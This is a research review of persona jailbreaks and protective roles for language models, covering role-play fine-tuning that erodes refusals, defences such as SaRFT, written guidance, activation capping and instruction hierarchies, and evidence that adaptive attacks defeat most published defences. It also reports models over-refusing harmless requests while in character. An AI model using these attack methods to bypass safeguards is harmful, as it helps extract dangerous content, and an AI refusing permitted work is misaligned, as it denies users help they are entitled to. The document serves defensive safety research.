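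The comparison with a prompted role has a similar problem, because the prompted model was not trained on the 240 refusals. Prefilling attacks on LRC-4B succeeded 16.7% of the time when the safe character was only in the system prompt, and 5.0% of the time when it was trained into the weights. Refusal training with no character reduced the rate to 12.7%, about a third of the difference. On the standard tests, refusal training alone accounts for about three-quarters of the trained role's advantage over the prompted one.

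The researchers also measured how consistently each model answered a different personality questionnaire, using entropy, which is lower when a model strongly favours one of the five possible answers. Gemma's entropy barely changed (from 1.04 to 1.00), although its attack success rate fell further than any other model's. Qwen3 4B Instruct became much less consistent, with entropy rising from 0.20 to 0.91. A more stable personality therefore does not seem to explain the safety gains.

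The everyday scenarios mainly made the models less strict. Adding them to the questionnaire items and refusals used in training raised the average attack success rate on all six models, most sharply on LRC-4B, from 2.6% to 18.8%. It also raised the share of harmless requests that each model fully answered, from 25.6% to 48.8% on LRC-4B.

### Role-play training can weaken refusals

Developers also train characters into models to make them more entertaining. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects safety by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on 95 characters. The model's average role-playing score, based on how closely its answers matched reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

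The loss of safety depended on the character. After training, the model refused 94.0% of harmful requests as Queen Catherine and 88.9% as Stephen Hawking, but only 44.7% as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, and 23.5% as the horror-film killer Freddy Krueger. These percentages are consistent with a test of 1,000 requests on which the original model refused 91.4%. If they come from that test, training on a benevolent character may reduce safety only slightly or not at all, which would be encouraging for safe-role training.

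The researchers' remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), first looks for training examples likely to weaken safety. It uses two prompted versions of the original model, one with the character's profile and the other with the profile plus unsafe instructions. For each question x and answer y, it compares both versions with the unprompted model:

s_role = log [P_role(y | x) / P(y | x)]

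s_unsafe = log [P_unsafe(y | x) / P(y | x)]

An example counts as harmful if s_unsafe is the larger score. Both scores have the same denominator, so s_unsafe is larger when the unsafe version is more likely than the role-playing version to give the answer. The method flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

SaRFT keeps the flagged examples in the training data but adds a penalty when the model's predictions on them move away from the original model's:

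L = L_CE + λ × L_KL

Here L_CE is the usual loss for learning the character's answers, L_KL measures the change in predictions on the flagged examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table gives averages over ten characters for the original model, ordinary role-play training and SaRFT.

| Model | Role-playing score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
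| Llama 3 8B | 21.5 / 26.6 / 26.9 | 95.1 / 73.0 / 87.1% | 78.8 / 46.1 / 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8 / 26.4 / 26.3 | 94.3 / 81.3 / 92.0% | 45.6 / 47.3 / 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.9 / 28.6 / 28.7 | 98.1 / 91.4 / 95.2% | 30.4 / 35.9 / 39.5% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the refusals lost on plain harmful requests without noticeably lowering the role-playing score. The jailbreak results are harder to interpret, because ordinary role-play training slightly increased refusals on Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to attacks that hide the request in a cipher or computer code, which the trained models may have become worse at reading. If so, the increase does not reflect better judgement.

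Choosing the right examples mattered mainly for jailbreaks. On Llama, applying the same penalty to randomly chosen examples raised refusals of plain harmful requests from 73.0% to 82.9%, about 70% of SaRFT's improvement. Refusals of jailbreaks stayed at about 46%, whereas SaRFT raised them to 62.5%.

### Safe characters without retraining

*The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes the same conflict between playing a character convincingly and staying safe, and proposes adjusting the balance according to the risk of each combination of character and request. Liao, Wan and colleagues avoid retraining in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (2026), because people outside a company usually can't change the weights of its closed models.

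Their system builds up written guidance: safety rules for every character, rules for how a particular character should refuse, and examples of good answers. One model writes attacks aimed at the character while another answers in character. When a judge finds an answer unsafe or out of character, the system revises the guidance. It later adds the relevant parts to the prompt for each new request. A model playing D'Artagnan then refuses to provide a recipe for poison, saying that poison is a coward's weapon, while one playing Freddy Krueger refuses by mocking the user.

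The guidance raised Kimi-K2's role-playing score from 24.6 to 35.4 and its jailbreak refusal rate from 62.5% to 78.3%. GPT-5.2's role-playing score rose from 23.4 to 35.6, and its refusal rate from 79.6% to 84.0%. The two parts of the guidance, examples and rules, had somewhat different effects. Removing the examples lowered Kimi-K2's role-playing score to 26.5, and removing the rules lowered its refusal rate to 73.1%.

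These jailbreak figures cover only attacks that use ciphers or code. Liao and colleagues list AIM, the amoral AI persona, among their test attacks but leave it out of their main results. A smaller test, more relevant to personas, used 100 requests from the strongest version of their own character-specific attacker. The refusal rate rose from 62% without guidance to 76% with it.

The researchers also claim an advantage over SaRFT, but they compare SaRFT on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to their own system on much larger ones. Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters, and even without guidance it refused more of these jailbreaks than any SaRFT model. The comparison therefore can't show whether written guidance works better than training.

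### Keeping activations near the Assistant

Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker cannot switch it off with a prompt.

One way to do this uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automated process can find one from a written description of a trait. The process compares activations from answers that show the trait with activations from answers that do not:

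v = mean activation (with trait) − mean activation (without trait)

Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along v shows whether the trait is present. Lu and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with using these vectors to detect changes caused by fine-tuning. This could help developers notice when role-play training has changed more than a model's style. But adding a desirable trait can have unsafe effects, as Li, Yang and colleagues found with conscientiousness and agreeableness.

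Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis in a similar way:

a = mean activation (default Assistant) − mean activation (fully played roles)

Researchers tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harm by having models, including Qwen 3 32B, answer an unrelated question in one of 275 roles and then sending a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

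Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. Requests for coding or editing help kept the models near the Assistant, but emotional disclosures and questions about the models' consciousness moved them away. A safe role may therefore weaken during a conversation even when nobody is attacking it.

The researchers' remedy is activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

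h ← h − a × min(⟨h, a⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, a is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, a⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2a to the activation, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 8, nothing changes. Steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to every token's activation, even when the position is already above the minimum.

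Lu and colleagues set τ close to the default Assistant's average position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers to Shah and colleagues' persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, these jailbreaks usually worked on the unprotected models, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful-answer rates of roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ by comparing results on these same tests, so the method may look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

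The experiments did not include frontier models or models trained to reason. None of the four benchmarks measured role-playing, the ability that a cap near the Assistant seems most likely to harm. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading. With the cap, Qwen still took the part, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

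## Why attack roles and defence roles are not mirror images

There is a simple argument that protective roles should work as well as harmful ones. If a persona jailbreak works by giving more weight to a character who would comply, describing a character who would refuse should remove that weight. In the mixture formula, multiplying a character's odds by ten and then dividing them by ten restores the original odds, whoever writes the text.

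Some of the evidence fits this argument. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a jailbreak prompt instructed Qwen2.5 7B to play a character with no restrictions. The model complied when it had no other persona, but refused when the system prompt made it a "Safety Monitor".

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version. Their mixture has only two parts, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one, P₋, whose weight is α before anyone has written a prompt. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some prompt can make the model behave almost entirely like P₋ as long as α is above zero. Leaving out smaller terms, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

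L ≈ (1/β) × log(1/α) + (β′/β) × |s₀|

Here, |s₀| is the length of any protective text at the start, and β and β′ are lower and upper estimates of how far one sentence shifts the log-odds between the two parts. For Llama 2 13B, the researchers estimated β at 20 and β′ at 30, so an attacker could cancel each protective sentence with about one and a half sentences of their own. In their experiment, about three sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour, and about one more was needed when there was a protective prompt. However, they tested agreeableness, which differs considerably from refusing harmful requests.

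In this theory, protective text cancels harmful text only up to a limit, which the attacker can exceed. Five other differences might also favour the attacker. An attacker needs only one success, and usually writes after the defender and can adapt. The default assistant already refuses most plain requests, which leaves a protective role little to improve. A role may also change a model's attitude without helping it to recognise disguised harm, and a stricter role may make the model refuse harmless requests.

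### An invented example

Suppose a model contains two characters. A permissive one has a weight of 1% and complies with 95% of harmful requests, while the assistant has a weight of 99% and complies with 1%. Overall, the model complies with 0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.9% of harmful requests.

An attacker then writes text that multiplies the odds of the permissive character by 200, and a defender writes a safe role that divides them by 4. These are the results:

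| Situation | Odds of the permissive character | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no safe role | 1 to 99 | 1.9% |
| No attack, safe role | 1 to 396 | 1.2% |
| Attack, no safe role | About 2 to 1 | 64% |
| Attack, safe role | About 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Attack four times stronger, safe role | About 2 to 1 | 64% |

The safe role nearly halves the original attack's success rate, but an attacker who multiplies the odds of success by another factor of 4 restores it completely. The role would have to divide the odds by about 45 to bring the original attack's success rate down to 5%.

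### How little a default assistant leaves to gain

In the example, the safe role lowers the rate of harmful answers by 31 percentage points under attack but by only 0.7 points without one, even though it divides the odds by 4 both times. A permissive role of the same strength would raise the rate without an attack by 2.7 points, from 1.9% to 4.7%. The effects differ in size because they depend on the starting rate. If the model answered half of all harmful requests to begin with, the permissive role would raise the rate to 77% and the safe role would lower it to 21%, which are nearly equal changes.

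Attack success rates on real models are often close to zero to begin with. Before Park and colleagues added their jailbreaks, no plain harmful request succeeded in any role they tested, so no role could have lowered the rate. Ye and colleagues report success rates of 0–4% on six OpenAI models, both for plain harmful requests and for standard jailbreaks.

This starting point also affects how to interpret the early GPT-3.5 Turbo study that Pang and colleagues cite as evidence against prompted positive personas. The bad persona raised the toxicity score of comments by 0.51, but the good persona could have lowered it by at most 0.11.

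The evidence therefore supports this explanation for plain requests, but it has little bearing on requests that come with an effective attack. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, success rates rose to between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models, which left plenty of successful attacks for a defence to prevent. A high starting rate also doesn't guarantee that a role will help, since a safety persona made no difference to the R1 models in Hu and colleagues' study.

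### One success against many attempts

The 33% in the example is the chance of success on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried three times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 64% for one attempt with no safe role. A defence can therefore nearly halve the success rate per attempt and still fail against someone willing to repeat the attack.

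*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this from a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Each defence had to withstand every participant, even if most of them failed.

This disadvantage applies to every kind of defence, so it can't explain why a role would do worse than a list of rules. Defenders can also use repetition, for example by generating several answers and releasing only the safest. In Wolf and colleagues' theory this helps very little, because the length of the attack needed to succeed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. With β at 20, choosing the best of 100 answers would lengthen the attack by about a quarter of a sentence.

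Separate checkers help the defence more, because a harmful answer has to get past every checker that can reject it. However, an attack that gets past one may also get past the others.

### Writing last and adapting

A deployer usually writes the defence role before the conversation begins, and the attacker responds to it. This could help the attacker, whose text comes after the role and who can learn from earlier attempts.

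The evidence for an effect of order is weak. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models system prompts containing two opposing personas, such as a helpful one and a cautious one, with neither given priority. One persona dominated in 45% of answers, 30% were compromises, and 23% gave a separate response for each persona. Reversing the order of the personas had only a small effect. None of the personas was a jailbreak, but the result makes it doubtful that a role dominates simply because it comes last.

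The study also gives some reason to doubt that two roles cancel out. In the simple mixture, every answer comes from one character or the other, which fits the 45% but not the compromises. Even among the compromises, 35% leaned towards one persona. A defender who adds a cautious role could therefore get an answer that sounds cautious but still gives the attacker much of what they asked for.

The attacker's ability to adapt matters more. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, revising their attacks in response to what worked. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most of them. One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's real task after any untrusted material, so the defender's text comes last. Fixed attacks on it succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive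 attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Knowing about the defence can also help an attacker. Another defence, MELON, looks for hidden commands by running the model twice and comparing its actions. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with it. Keeping a protective role secret might therefore help somewhat, but a persistent attacker could still get past it.

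None of the 12 defences assigned a protective persona, and many of the tests involved prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. The researchers also assumed an attacker with ample computing power. In Park and colleagues' experiments, attackers gained little from preparing for an ordinary role. Protective roles are probably vulnerable to adaptive attacks too, but nobody in these studies measured how vulnerable they are.

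#### Instruction priority

In principle, a model could give the defender's text priority regardless of who writes last. Developers call this an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a procedure in which the model starts with all possible answers and goes through the sources of instructions from most to least trusted. At each step, the model keeps only the answers that satisfy that source's instructions. If none would remain, it ignores whatever conflicts with the more trusted sources.

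This procedure works best when the system prompt clearly rules something out. If the system prompt only makes the model a school principal, and a user asks it to write as a smuggler, the model has to infer whether a principal could do that. A rule against explaining how to smuggle drugs leaves less to interpretation. A role prompt might therefore benefit less from an instruction hierarchy than a list of rules would, but this has not been tested.

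Older models followed the instruction hierarchy poorly. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models contradictory formatting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed an instruction given alone 75–91% of the time, but when instructions conflicted, they obeyed the system prompt only 10–46% of the time on average. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes the boundary between system and user instructions as brittle, though the evaluations it cites date from 2024 and 2025.

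The attacker's advantage depends partly on the model's training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against a second model that kept revising its attacks. The trained model withstood 88.2% of adaptive attacks by people, up from 63.8%. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. However, these experiments didn't test personas.

A long conversation can also help the defender. In Wolf and colleagues' theory, each refusal stays in the conversation and makes further refusals more likely, so an attacker who begins with a weak prompt has to write more later. The attacker can still start a new conversation, which removes the earlier refusals.

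### Attitude and recognition

A role could make a model less willing to cause harm without making it better at noticing harm. A model playing a cautious schoolteacher might refuse an obvious request for weapon-making instructions but answer the same request when an attacker presents it as a routine safety exercise. An attack role can work even if the model doesn't recognise that the request is harmful.

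One of Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiments is compatible with this. On Qwen3-8B, combining protective roles with a list of principles or worked examples gave better results than either part alone. The added text may have supplied information about harm that the roles lacked. But the extra safety text could also have made the model stricter without improving its ability to recognise harm.

The critic results count against this explanation. As a critic, DeepSeek-V3 rejected nearly all the unsafe drafts it had written in the same protective roles, so it must have recognised the harm, unless it was rejecting almost everything. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements of role-play also suggest that models still recognise harmful requests.

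The model may therefore fail more at acting on what it recognises than at recognising it. But the critics faced only a fixed set of jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks can defeat checkers too. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four separate detectors they tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Most of these detectors were small classifiers, and the attackers could see their scores, so a role-based critic might do better, but its score on a fixed benchmark is not enough to show that it would.

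### The cost in harmless answers

Attackers don't care whether their persona makes a model worse at answering ordinary questions, but deployers do. This limits how strict a protective role can be. The invented example contains only harmful requests, so a role that divided the odds by 45 would look better than one that divided them by 4.

*IH-Challenge* describes a risk in training a model to protect passwords. The model can score well by refusing whenever it sees one, even if the system prompt says that the password is not confidential. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues also trained the model on harmless requests that looked forbidden. Its score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on their own over-refusal test, where higher is better, and stayed about the same on a test from another dataset (0.91 and 0.90). Greater safety therefore doesn't have to mean more refusals, but the trained model's answers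 won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, o1, down from 71% before training.

Roles can cause over-refusal. In *Persistent Personas?*, models playing fictional characters increasingly refused harmless requests as the conversation went on, especially requests for information about public or fictional people. These refusals were most common when the conversation was about the character. When the user was pursuing a task, the model more often replied with an explanation. However, nobody designed these characters for safety. Protective roles may plausibly cause over-refusal too, but we don't know how much.

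Attackers can face a trade-off too, since jailbreaks made some models less capable in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A persona that gets an answer but makes it less accurate may not give the attacker what they need.

### A test that would isolate the effect

Park and colleagues made a good start by keeping the attack fixed and changing the role. To find out why attack roles and defence roles differ, researchers would need to test the same texts in every position, on the same models and with the same requests.

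The test could use three texts: a permissive role, a protective role and a list of principles. The user's message and the system prompt would each contain one of these texts or none. The five checker options would be no checker, a checker with no added text, and a checker with each of the three texts. This gives 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 combinations. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each model would need 16,000 conversations.

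The texts should be about the same length and give equally explicit instructions. Otherwise, comparing "be a school principal" with a page of rules would mix the effect of the role with the effect of the detail. The number of critics and revision rounds must also match. Another pair of prompts could separate the name of a role from the instruction to follow that role's values, which Zhou and colleagues always used together.

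Experiments should test harmful requests both on their own and with a fixed jailbreak that succeeds about half the time when there is no role. A rate near half leaves room for a role to raise or lower it, and makes effects easier to detect. In the invented example, with separate groups of requests, reliably detecting the fall from 1.9% to 1.2% would take about 5,000 requests per group, while detecting the fall from 64% to 33% would take about 40.

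A further stage would use adaptive attacks, in which attackers develop a new attack for each defence, with the same number of attempts, computing budget and information each time. Doing this for all 80 combinations would be expensive, so researchers could test only the protective role, the principles and the controls, each in both the system prompt and the checker. They should report how often the attacker has succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because a defence may delay an attack without stopping it.

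The possible explanations predict different results. If the attacker has an advantage from writing last, a protective role in the user's message should overcome a permissive role in the system prompt. If the attacker's ability to adapt matters more, the two roles should have similar effects when attacks are fixed, and the protective role should be weaker only when attackers can revise their prompts. If a protective role only makes a checker stricter, the checker will reject more harmless answers as well as more harmful ones, and its d′ will stay the same.
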